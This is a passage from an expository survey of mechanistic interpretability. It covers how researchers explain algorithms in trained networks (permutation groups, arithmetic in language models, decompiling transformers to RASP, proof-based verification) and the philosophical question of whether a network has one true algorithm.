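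In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the rotation account to the task of combining permutations. A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the permutations. They proposed that the network looks up the matrices for x and y, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each answer z. The proposed comparison uses the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for "undo z, then do y, then x". With three objects and 2 × 2 matrices, the trace is 2 if z is right and 0 or −1 otherwise.

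In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same task and concluded instead that neurons sort permutations into cosets, such as all the permutations that send object 2 to object 4. A neuron stays off when the right answer is in its coset. When it is on, it lowers the logits of the answers in that coset relative to the others.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. In a simplified version of their account for five objects, each object has a number, v₁ to v₅. For every pair of objects i and j, a unit computes

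ReLU(v_p − v_q),

where p is the object that x sends to i, and q is the object to which y sends j. The unit then lowers the logit of every answer that sends j to i.

If the right answer sends j to i, then p and q are the same object and the unit is off, so no unit lowers the right answer's logit. Five units could lower a wrong answer's logit. Across these units, p takes each of the five objects once, and so does q, so the five differences add up to zero. If v₁ to v₅ are all different, some of the differences are not zero, so at least one is positive and lowers the wrong answer's logit. The right answer therefore always has the highest logit, and the network does not need to multiply two matrices.

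In every network that Wu and colleagues examined, individual neurons had the properties that Chughtai's and Stander's teams had reported. But Chughtai's team had not worked out how the ReLUs multiply matrices, and Stander's coset account didn't specify the weights precisely enough to guarantee the right answer. Wu and colleagues' account also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The smallest complete circuit needs 25 units for the common one and 100 for the rare one.

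### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by using each to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy, an approach that Jason Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024. Their program works as follows:

1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised network that follows the proposed algorithm exactly.
2. For each input, it finds a margin by which the idealised network is sure to prefer the right answer.
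3. It calculates a limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones in favour of a wrong answer.
4. It counts the inputs for which the margin exceeds this limit.

If the idealised network favours the right answer by a margin of 5, and the real network differs from it by at most 3, the real network must also choose the right answer. If the difference could be as large as 6, the program can't count that input as correct, even though the real network may answer it correctly. A wrong explanation can make the bound weak but never false, because the program compares the idealised network with the real weights.

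Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of permutations gives a perfect bound on its accuracy without any understanding of how it works, and a bound of 0% takes no computation at all. An explanation is useful if it gives a good bound with less computation than trying every input. In Wu and colleagues' account, the idealised network treats every pair alike, so the program needs to run it only once to find the margin. If the real network didn't have nearly this structure, the limit in step 3 would be too large and the bound would fall sharply. A tighter bound with the same computation, or the same bound with less, is therefore evidence that the explanation captures more of the network's structure.

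Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. The bound was near 100% for about half of the networks (at least 95% for 45 of them) and 0% for about half. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. Their best attempt to build a proof from the coset account gave a bound of 0% for every network.

Many of the failed proofs revealed networks that the explanation did not fit. In some of these networks, the units did not share one set of numbers, and in others, some pairs of objects had no unit. When the researchers left out these networks, the average bound rose from 50% to 92%.

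A bound of 0% doesn't refute an explanation, because a better proof might exist. The coset account describes real properties of the neurons, but Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst case for everything it leaves unspecified. Interventions were less useful for judging the account, because when they repeated Stander's interventions on a network that could not be using the coset algorithm, the effects were in the same direction as in Stander's results.

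Even a perfect bound doesn't show that an explanation is the only one. The theorem is about the network's accuracy, which depends on the function it computes. The evidence about the algorithm comes from how the proof saves time, and different explanations can save the same amount. For example, the two students' readings of the XOR network, described earlier, group the same weighted sum in different ways but lead to the same idealised network, so they would support the same bound. One explanation may also give a tighter bound while another gives a faster proof, and then someone has to decide which matters more. The method also needs a definition of the right answer for every input, which exists for permutations but not for most of what a language model does.

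### Three accounts of addition in language models

Language models learn addition from text along with everything else. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama3-8B and three other models on arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". They found that about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce most correct answers. A typical neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as a result between 150 and 180 or an even first number. Many of these neurons raise the logits of all the answers that fit their pattern, and the correct answer gets the highest logit because it fits many patterns at once.

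An automatic test matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one pattern that Nikankin and colleagues had defined. Removing all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on sums that fit the pattern, and by less on other sums. The researchers conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm. They acknowledge that they looked for patterns people can recognise, so a different list might give a different description.

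In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) described the same operation with geometry. They found that models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of several periods. Two of their models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, were also in Nikankin's study. In GPT-J, MLPs 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b from the helices for a and b, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. They concluded that all three of their models use the Clock algorithm.

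*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs, which connect learned features, to study how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph has two parallel paths. On one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5, and the two paths together give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which does not appear in the graph.

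The same last-digit feature was active when the model had to predict the year of a journal's 36th volume. The year before the journal began was 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36, or 1995. Replacing this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998, as the graph implies. This is good evidence that the feature affects the answer, but the researchers say their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

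### Do the accounts conflict?

Much of the disagreement is about vocabulary. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 has a pattern that repeats every ten numbers, and we can write any such pattern as a combination of waves whose periods divide evenly into ten. A neuron that responds to a range of sums corresponds to waves with longer periods. All three accounts can therefore describe the same facts about 36 + 59:

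| Fact | Heuristic neurons | Helix | Attribution graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the sum ends in 5 | on for results ending in 5 | halfway round the circle of period 10 | last-digit path |
| the sum is roughly 95 | on for results from, say, 90 to 100 | near the end of the circle of period 100 | rough-size path |

*Close enough?* (2026) describes earlier evidence for a similar division, a 2024 study in which MLPs used slow waves to approximate the size of an answer and attention layers used fast waves to compute remainders.

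The accounts conflict over how the model gets from a and b to their sum. A rotation applies one rule to every pair of numbers, while a lookup table needs a separate entry for each pair of final digits. Removing the entry for 6 and 9 should make the model worse only at adding numbers that end in those digits, but removing the circle of period 10 should make it worse at adding numbers with any final digits.

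The helix for a + b is weak evidence that a model uses the Clock, because any method that computes the sum could store the result on a helix. The Pizza also produces the cosine and sine of the total angle, scaled by a factor that depends on a − b. The attribution graph has a different weakness. Its features come from a transcoder trained to use few of them at a time, which might represent a rotation as a set of table entries, much as Olah's transcoder memorised a point.

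*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) brings several of these approaches together in Llama-3.1-8B. When asked a question such as "what month is six months after August?", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. It does not rotate six steps round a circle, as we might expect given that it represents the months in a circle.

The researchers tested this by swapping activations between prompts. Copying the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying from the months question into an addition prompt made it output 14, or sometimes 114. In over 60% of these swaps the model gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and it never output a month. The circle of months appeared at the position where the model gives its answer only several layers after the addition, so a researcher who had found only the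 circle would have described the wrong algorithm.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. These form separate clusters, each computing the sum for one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. A neuron that responds to a simple numerical pattern therefore also writes to a particular circle, which supports treating heuristics and helices as descriptions of the same parts. The researchers had to use ten times the normal strength to change the model's answers by moving the activations round these circles. They take this as a sign that the circles alone may not fully control the later layers.

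A model may also use more than one method at once. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) finds that heuristics describe how models compare measurements, but adds that its methods do not identify a unique algorithm and that exact calculation could exist alongside the heuristics.

### Longer sums

Most of these experiments use sums whose answers fit in a single token. In longer sums, the model writes the answer a digit at a time, starting from the left, so it needs to know what to carry from columns it has not yet written. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B with sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity,

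Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. If the next two columns add up to 14 and 11 and the rest are zero, Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1.

If the estimate is slightly noisy, the model should make most of its mistakes when Φ is close to a whole number, and the wrong digits should usually be off by exactly one. Wen and colleagues found both patterns. They also found that the model's final-layer activations change gradually with Φ, which they would not need to do if the model recorded the carry exactly. A list of heuristics for final digits and approximate sizes would not have predicted where these errors occur, even if it described every two-digit sum correctly.

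## Turning trained transformers into programs

An account of how a model adds two-digit numbers may not apply to ten-digit sums, and a circuit usually covers only one kind of prompt. A program can handle inputs of any length, so some researchers try to describe transformers as programs. They often use RASP (the Restricted Access Sequence Processing language), which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021. Its operations correspond roughly to the parts of a transformer:

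- An elementwise operation applies the same function at every position, like an MLP.
- A select operation compares positions in pairs and marks some of the pairs, like the pattern of attention in an attention head.
- An aggregate operation averages a value over the marked positions, like the output of an attention head.

For example, this program finds the share of characters so far that are "x":

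| Step | x | a | c | x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| elementwise: is this an x? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| select: this position and all earlier ones | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| aggregate: average over the selected positions | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

### Networks with a known program

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It builds an MLP for each elementwise operation and an attention head for each select and aggregate pair, then arranges them in layers. Every variable gets directions in activation space that nothing else uses. In the compiled version of the program above, each position holds 14 numbers. Twelve encode the input, one records whether the character is an x, and one holds the share.

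Because a compiled network's program is known, researchers can check whether an interpretability method recovers it. But Miller and colleagues used one such network to show that even then, the correct circuit depends on the type of ablation. Compiled networks are also very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they don't store several features in the same directions. A method that just listed the non-zero weights might do well on a compiled network and be useless on a trained one.

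*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers trained by gradient descent to follow known algorithms. All but one of the algorithms come from RASP programs, and the other is a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. The training method assigns each variable of the algorithm to a component of the network. It then replaces the variable's value, in both the algorithm and the network, with its value from another input, and penalises the network if the two outputs differ. Unassigned components could still affect the output, so the method also replaces their values with those from other inputs and penalises any change in the output.

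The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinary network. The benchmark can also separate methods that were hard to rank before. ACDC clearly did better on it than a method that learns which components to keep, whereas an earlier comparison of the two was inconclusive.

A method that fails on these networks probably can't be trusted elsewhere. Success is weaker evidence that a method will work elsewhere, because the training removes some of the main difficulties. If a backup component took over when a value was swapped, the output would not match the algorithm's, so training discourages backups like those in GPT-2. Each network also performs only one task, and Gupta and colleagues say this gives it too few features to show superposition. Most importantly, we know these networks follow a short program because someone trained them to, but an ordinary network may not follow one.

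### An exact but enormous translation

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) work with small transformers trained in the usual way. They first rewrite each entire network as a program in their own version of RASP, in which aggregation is a weighted average, as in real attention.

The main obstacle is layer norm, a step that rescales the activations x before they enter a component:

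(x − x̄)γ/s + β.

Here x̄ is the average of the activations, s is approximately their standard deviation, and γ and β are learned constants. Since s changes with the input, this step isn't linear. Huang and colleagues assume that they can replace it with

(x − x̄)γ′ + β,

where γ′ is constant, without changing what the network does. The input to each component is then a sum of contributions that arrived by different routes, and the program has a separate variable for each route. If the assumption holds exactly, the program computes the same function as the network. The network's activations at every layer can also be recovered from the program's variables, so this step preserves the computation as well as the outputs.

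But the program is far too long to read. If each layer has four heads, and each head makes a new version of every variable, the number of variables grows fivefold per layer. It doubles again if each MLP treats its inputs separately, an approximation that the method makes later. Over four layers, the 2 starting variables (token and position) then become 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Each head also needs a line for every pair of variables it could compare, which comes to 4 × 2,000² = 16 million lines in the last layer alone.

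### Making the program short

The next step is pruning. Each connection has a gate that, when closed, replaces the signal with a learned constant. Training closes as many gates as it can while keeping the output probabilities close to the original network's. It starts with large groups of the program's lines, so nobody has to write them all out. Training also chooses the constants for layer norm and, where possible, replaces each MLP with several new ones that take one input each.

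The method then tries to replace the remaining learned matrices and functions with standard operations from a library. One compares tokens for equality, another selects the position just before the current one, and another keeps only the largest of several values. In the published programs, standard operations replaced 34% of the select operations, 30% of the operations that produce logits and 19% of the MLP operations. People have to interpret the rest from tables of numbers.

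Huang and colleagues consider a translation successful if its match accuracy is at least 90%. Match accuracy is a strict form of fidelity: the share of inputs on which the program and the network make the same prediction at every position that counts in training.

### The most frequent character

One task is to name the most frequent letter in a string. Huang and colleagues trained a one-layer and a four-layer network on it, both with four heads per layer. The full translations have 56 and 16,201,616 lines, but pruning reduces both to equivalent three-line programs:

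1. Average all the tokens so far, which gives the share of each.
2. Use each letter's share as its logit, and ignore the special tokens.
3. Convert the logits to probabilities.

Suppose the input is "babc", with one marker before it and one after. At the second marker, the share of b is 2/6, while a, c and the two markers have 1/6 each, so b has the highest logit. After the method substitutes standard operations, the programs match 99% of the one-layer network's answers and almost all of the four-layer network's.

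Another program uses averages to count. Its task is to read brackets nested up to four deep, with a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one, and predict which symbols may come next. The program has only the share of each symbol, but the start marker occurs exactly once, so its share serves as a unit. After the marker and "aab", the shares are 1/4 for the marker, 2/4 for a and 1/4 for b. The share of a is one unit larger than the share of b, so one bracket is open. The program allows another a if this difference is below four units, a b if it is above zero, and the end of the string if it is zero.

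The choice of RASP matters because a finite automaton could do the same task. RASP is reasonable for a transformer, which compares and averages positions instead of updating a single state.

### Which networks the method can translate

Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. A network that still answers correctly on the longer inputs is said to length-generalise. Earlier researchers had conjectured that transformers do this on tasks that have short RASP programs.

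Of the 11 algorithmic tasks, eight had a network that length-generalised, and the method translated a network for all eight. It failed on the other three, which were copying strings with repeated symbols, parity and binary addition. Of the 17 formal languages, 14 had a network that length-generalised. The method succeeded on nine of those and failed on the other three languages, whose networks did not generalise.

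In the five languages where a network generalised but the method failed, a constant couldn't replace what layer norm did. One of these is the no-000 language, whose smallest automaton has four states. The network made no mistakes at any tested length, so its behaviour has a short description, but the method couldn't find a short program in the network.

To see how much the results depend on chance, the researchers trained ten networks with different random seeds for each of the eight algorithmic tasks:

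| Task | Generalised | Translated | Different pruned graphs | Different programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| most frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| most frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| sorting | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
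| copying backwards, no repeated tokens | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

Ten networks trained to find the most frequent letter produced seven different pruned graphs but only one program, so they ran the same steps in different places. Nine networks trained to copy strings backwards produced four programs. Successful translation was also less closely linked to generalisation than in the main results. The method translated two networks trained on the interleaved task although neither generalised, and it failed on three networks that could copy strings of every length that had no repeated pairs.

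Pruning the same network with different settings gave fairly stable results. For 10 of the 21 networks, all the runs that passed the 90% test gave the same program. For 17, including those 10, every run's graph either contained the published graph or was part of it.

### Cases that don't match

The 90% threshold is stricter for tasks with longer answers, because an answer counts as a match only if the program agrees with the network on every token. If mismatches were independent across tokens, matching on 90% of 100-token answers would require matching on about 99.9% of tokens. For a task with a one-token answer, such as finding the most frequent letter, the program can differ from the network on one input in ten and still meet the threshold.

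It matters which inputs the program and the network disagree on. In most tasks, the lengths of the test inputs are spread evenly up to 150, so a program could fail on every input longer than 135 and still pass. Random mismatches might just come from rounding the network's weights, but a cluster would suggest that the program lacks a step.

Some published programs fall below 90% in their final form because later steps have looser limits. One program for the interleaved task fell from 92% to 80% when the method substituted standard operations and simplified the remaining matrices, and one for counting fell from 94% to 86%. The later steps made these programs easier to read but less accurate as descriptions of their networks.

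### Two programs for copying

It is harder to tell whether a different short program would also pass. Huang and colleagues extracted two programs from one training run. The task was to copy a string in which no pair of neighbouring tokens occurs twice. If the string is "abac" and the network has copied "aba", the last token doesn't determine the next one, because "a" is followed by "b" in one place and "c" in another, so the network needs the last two tokens, "ba".

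The program from step 3,300 of training gives each position one point if the token before it is a, and another if the token before that is b:

| Position in the string | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token | a | b | a | c |
| Previous token is a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Token before that is b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Position 4 has the highest total, so the program outputs c. The program from the end of training instead uses an MLP to combine each token with the two before it into a single symbol. Ordinary tokens give 16³ = 4,096 possible symbols. The program looks for a combination that begins with "ba", finds "bac", and outputs its last token, c.

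Huang and colleagues conclude that the network's mechanism changed during training while its performance stayed almost the same. That may well be right, but the 90% test alone could not have shown it. The step-3,300 program is right on about 99% of inputs, and the final network is right on at least 99.7% in every range of lengths. Each input has only one right answer, so the two must agree on roughly 98% or more. The earlier program would therefore pass the test as a description of the final network, and would match that network better than the program extracted from it, which agrees with it on 91% of inputs.

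In general, any correct program produces the same outputs as any network that has nearly mastered the task. The hand-written sorting program that Lindner and colleagues compiled counts how many numbers are smaller than each one, then moves each number to its place. The program extracted from a trained network repeatedly outputs the smallest number larger than its last output. Both sort correctly, so both would pass a test that only compares their outputs with the network's.

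The stronger evidence for an extracted program is that it was derived from the network itself. Pruning starts with the network's own weights and leaves a set of connections that is enough to produce the behaviour. Each later step weakens this evidence. The constants that replace pruned signals and the new MLPs are trained to preserve the output, and the standard operations are chosen because the answers stay the same. None of these steps tests whether changing one of the program's variables has the same effect as the matching change in the original network.

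### Does length generalisation count as separate evidence?

Huang and colleagues take their results as support for the idea that networks generalise to longer inputs because they run short programs. Part of the link between generalisation and short programs comes from the test itself. A correct program will match a network that is right at every length up to 150, but a short program is unlikely to match one that makes irregular mistakes beyond 50 tokens, even if that network runs a simple algorithm on short inputs.

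The researchers checked this with six networks that were almost perfect on short inputs but not on long ones. When they required the program to match the network only on inputs of up to 50 tokens, the method worked for three of the six. For those three, the original failure came from their mistakes on long inputs, not from how they handle short ones. The other three still could not be translated, so their internal computation seems to be more complicated, or at least beyond this method.

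The failure on the no-000 language also shows that a network can perform well and still not be translatable. The method needs a network whose layer norms can be made linear and whose connections can mostly be removed. A successful translation is therefore some evidence about the network's internals, even though the final program is accepted for its outputs. A more independent test would be to extract a program using only short inputs and check whether it predicts the network's outputs on long ones, including the network's mistakes.

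### Simplified models on new data

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. This requires finding the last bracket that is still open. The networks predicted closing brackets almost perfectly even when the brackets were arranged in ways that had not occurred in training, and were right about 75% of the time when the nesting was deeper than in training.

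The researchers then simplified the second layer's attention by keeping only the directions in which its inputs varied most. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements their predictions often differed, and the original was still almost always right, so someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the network generalizes.

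Another simplification, which gave all of the attention to the highest-scoring token instead of spreading it over several, had the opposite effect. It matched the original network everywhere except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better.

That result is relevant to extracted programs because Huang and colleagues multiply their standard matrices by 10,000, which also puts nearly all the attention on the highest-scoring tokens. Suppose the right token in a real network scores 5 points more than each of the others. If there are n others, its share of the attention is e⁵/(e⁵ + n), which is 75% when n is 50 but only 50% when n is 150. In the program, its share stays close to 100%. The program could therefore keep working on inputs where the network starts to fail. Huang and colleagues point out that trained networks often have large values in these matrices too, which would make the difference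 smaller.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained to complete Java code. After they simplified one attention head that helps repeat earlier words, the model kept 75% of its correct predictions of repeated words in Java, but as few as 61% in other programming languages. One explanation is that a feature that is important on new data can account for little of the variation on familiar data. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network in which keeping two directions preserved an easy feature perfectly, but a harder feature stayed at chance with fewer than four.

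Huang and colleagues reduce this risk by pruning on long inputs as well as short ones. But they still sample the inputs at random, so rare kinds of input may hardly appear.

### Proving that a circuit matches its formula

Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, replace sampling with proof. They train small networks of a special design on facts about families and graphs, such as who has a sister or which points lie within six steps of each other. A network counts as successful only if two statements hold for every input in a declared domain, such as all finite graphs of a certain kind:

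1. The network gives the same output as a formula extracted from it.
2. That formula is equivalent to the target rule.

To prove the first, their program divides all inputs into cases and calculates, for each case, a range that must contain the network's output. For "has a father", the output lies between −8.4355 and −8.4354 if the person has no father, and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 if they do. A positive output means yes, so the network computes exactly "there is someone who is this person's father", however large the family. A logical procedure then compares this formula with the target.

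This worked in 74 of 100 attempts on the main tasks and 22 of 40 on the supporting ones. Many of the failures were cases the procedure could not decide, and some of those networks may be correct.

The proofs revealed errors that testing missed. Two networks made no mistakes on the validation or test data for recognising points with exactly one or two outgoing connections, but their formulas also required some point in the graph not to be red. The networks gave wrong answers when Hara and Watanabe built graphs in which every point was red. In a separate experiment on reversing the direction of connections, a detector that checked only eight small graphs accepted all ten networks trained with its feedback, although two had learned the wrong rule.

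The extraction depends on the networks' special design, and checking requires knowing the target rule in advance, so the method cannot translate arbitrary existing transformers. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but real hardware rounds.

Even a complete proof of this kind shows only which function the network computes. One network learned to decide whether a point y lies within six steps of x by checking for a path of up to four steps, or a path of up to two steps followed by one of up to four. The target rule puts the longer part first, but the two rules are equivalent, so the network passed. The formula here does reflect the network's structure, because the two-step and four-step tests are separate networks that it reuses. But for another task, deciding whether a point is next to a red one, the raw formula had 355,428 characters before the researchers simplified it to a short rule.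 The short rule preserves every output but omits most of the original formula's steps.

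## Whether a network has one true algorithm

Philosophers and linguists argued about how to choose between equivalent descriptions of what people do long before researchers found such descriptions of networks. A grammar is a set of rules that generates the sentences of a language, and different grammars can generate the same sentences. If two such grammars fit everything a speaker says, it is unclear what could make one of them the grammar the speaker actually uses.

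### Fitting a rule and following it

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagines boys at one Danish school learning English from an old-fashioned grammar based on Latin, and boys at another school learning it from a modern one. The two grammars generate the same sentences, so both fit every boy's speech. For Quine, a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it, so each grammar guides only the boys who learned it. Both grammars also fit the speech of native speakers who never studied grammar, but neither guides them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* compares this to a cyclist who rounds a corner in line with the equations of physics without knowing them.

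The linguist Noam Chomsky held that native speakers follow particular rules, although they can't state them, so one of two equivalent grammars can be right and the other wrong. Quine asked what evidence could show which is right. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and another divides it into A and BC. Asking native speakers which division is right doesn't help, because linguists haven't yet explained what the question means. Quine didn't think the problem was hopeless, but he wanted evidence beyond which sentences people accept, such as the inferences they draw or the rearrangements of a sentence they allow.

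Chomsky replied, in several works from the 1970s and 1980s, that this is the ordinary situation in science. Physicists also have to choose between theories that fit the same data, and they look for more data, as linguists can. Children can learn any human language, so they presumably share an inborn capacity for it. Facts about Japanese can therefore count against a grammar of English, by suggesting that no child with this capacity would arrive at that grammar. Experiments can also help. In 1965 Jerry Fodor and Thomas Bever played people recorded sentences with a click in them, and listeners tended to place the click closer to a boundary between major phrases than it really was. If listeners misplaced clicks in ABC towards the boundary between B and C, that would favour the division into AB and C.

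King argues in *Quine and Chomsky* that Chomsky didn't answer Quine, though most philosophers think he did. King prefers Michael Devitt's approach, which separates the rules that describe the structure of sentences from the rules by which people process them. This is close to the distinction between a function and an algorithm. Quine's own standard for when a rule guides behavior can't be applied to networks, because it requires that the rule-follower be able to state the rule, and a circuit can't. For networks, we need a standard that depends only on causes.

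### A language with a hundred sentences

Gareth Evans proposed such a standard in 1981, using a language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are 100 sentences. If "a" names John and "F" means bald, then "Fa" means that John is bald. Here are two theories of what the sentences mean:

- The sentence theory has 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of one whole sentence.
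- The word theory has 21 axioms: one for each name, one for each predicate, and one for how to combine them.

Both theories give every sentence the same meaning, so a speaker's understanding of the 100 sentences fits both. But the theories suggest different patterns of learning and loss:

| Event | If the speaker uses the sentence theory | If the speaker uses the word theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
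| learning the language | needs to learn all 100 sentences | can learn it from 10 sentences that include every name and predicate |
| finding out from one sentence that "a" names Jack, not John | corrects that sentence | corrects all ten sentences with "a" |
| an injury that destroys one axiom | loses one sentence | loses ten sentences, if the axiom is for a name or predicate |

The figure of ten assumes that the learner can tell which part of a sentence is the name and which part of the meaning belongs to the name. *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) explains that Evans's proposal treats a speaker's knowledge as a set of dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean. The right theory has to reflect the causal structure of the physical states behind those dispositions.

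In 1987 Martin Davies stated the requirement in terms of common causes. If a theory uses one axiom to derive the meanings of several sentences, then a single state of the speaker must help to cause the speaker's understanding of them all. Losing several sentences together is evidence for a common cause, but it can mislead. An injury might destroy ten separately stored sentences that happened to be next to each other in the brain. The speaker would lose every sentence with "a", as the word theory predicts, even though no single state had helped to cause the understanding of all ten.

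Common causes can also separate theories that are much more alike. The word theory has 21 axioms, but we can reduce it to 20 by building the combining rule into each predicate's axiom. With 21 axioms, a single state is involved in understanding all 100 sentences. Someone with damage to that state could still know whom "a" names and what "F" means but be unable to understand "Fa". With 20 axioms there is no such state, so this pattern would require damage to all ten predicate axioms.

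### Injury and ablation

Researchers can run Evans's test deliberately by ablating parts of a network. Suppose one network has a hidden unit for each of the 100 sentences, and another has a unit for each name and each predicate. Setting one unit to zero makes the first network lose one sentence and the second lose ten. Similarly, an ablation should do wider damage if a network adds by rotation than if it uses a lookup table.

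Researchers can ablate a single unit, undo the change and try another, whereas an injury usually damages whatever is nearby and can't be repeated. They can also replace one value with another, which no injury does. If we copy the name unit's activations from "Fb" into a run on "Fa", the word network should give the meaning of "Fb".

Some of the difficulties are the same, though. People can recover after an injury because other parts of the brain take over, much as GPT-2's backup heads do after an ablation. Ablating a whole layer could remove ten separate sentence units at once, as an injury could. And we can't use common causes to choose between descriptions that agree about every cause, such as the two students' readings of the XOR network.

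### When two algorithms are the same

Even with complete evidence about causes, we would need to know which differences make two algorithms different. The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise relation that holds between two programs exactly when they express the same algorithm. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* (Yanofsky, 2006) treats an algorithm as a group of programs that are essentially the same. The possible groupings range from counting every program as a separate algorithm to counting all programs that do the same job as one. Yanofsky proposed a relation that falls between these extremes for a limited class of programs, and *Galois Theory of Algorithms* (2010) describes it as a tentative answer.

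Blass and colleagues argue that no single equivalence relation can define when two programs implement the same algorithm, partly because the answer depends on what people want to do with the algorithms. Suppose program P needs the output of program Q. We can run Q once and store its output, which is fast but may take a lot of memory. Or we can run Q again every time P needs another character, which takes very little memory but is slow. Someone with plenty of time and memory would consider this a minor detail of implementation, but someone programming a small device could easily count the two methods as different algorithms.

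They also doubt that one person with one purpose would have a consistent standard for when two algorithms are the same. In their example, someone sorts a pile of exam papers by dividing it into stacks of at most s papers, sorting each stack by inserting papers one at a time, and merging the stacks. This is mergesort if s is 1 and insertion sort if s is the size of the whole pile. Increasing s from 7 to 8 hardly seems to create a new algorithm. But if no such step creates a new algorithm, and sameness carries over from each step to the next, then mergesort and insertion sort are the same algorithm.

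Most people would consider insertion sort and mergesort different algorithms. To sort 1,000 papers in random order, insertion sort needs about 250,000 comparisons and mergesort fewer than 10,000. There is no sharp boundary between the two, but they can still be different, just as a heap of sand differs from a few grains. Researchers can still compare algorithms precisely if they first choose which differences matter.

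### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva propose a way to test whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what it is. They define an interpretation as an algorithm described at a chosen level of detail. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

To apply it to two networks, they make variants of each by changing parts that seem to have no effect on the behaviour. They then compare activations by measuring how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into the other's. In each round, they ask of each network whether it is at least as close to its own variant as to the other network. If the answer is yes s times in n rounds, the score is

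congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

Each round has two comparisons, so s is at most 2n. If the networks share an interpretation, a network's own variant should have no advantage, so about half of the comparisons should favour it. Over ten rounds, the congruity is 0.9 if 11 of the 20 comparisons favour the network's own variant, and 0.1 if 19 do.

This score separated the sorting and counting procedures described near the start. Sun and Toneva also tried it on GPT-2 and Pythia models doing the indirect-object task. Earlier researchers had found that the Pythia models share a circuit that differs from the one in GPT-2. Consistent with that finding, average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. But the models within each family also had similar training data, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed. The test also depends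 on correctly identifying the parts that don't matter, so it has the same problems as choosing a circuit.

Sun and Toneva's theory explains why they had to choose a level of detail. If any level is allowed, we can describe every network as a single step from input to output, and all networks that compute the same function then share an interpretation. More detailed descriptions don't avoid the problem. We could build a large network that runs the sum and difference networks for XOR side by side and averages their outputs. Each small network would then be a correct simplification of the large one, although the two use different formulas. They conclude that without a fixed level of detail, any two networks that compute the same function count as running the same algorithm.

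### The realist case

Realists think a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, whether or not anyone finds it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls this the ur-explanation, the ideal account of what the network does on a given range of inputs, in terms of the structures it has learned. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at every layer. This requirement is much stricter than matching the outputs, and it rules out many rival explanations.

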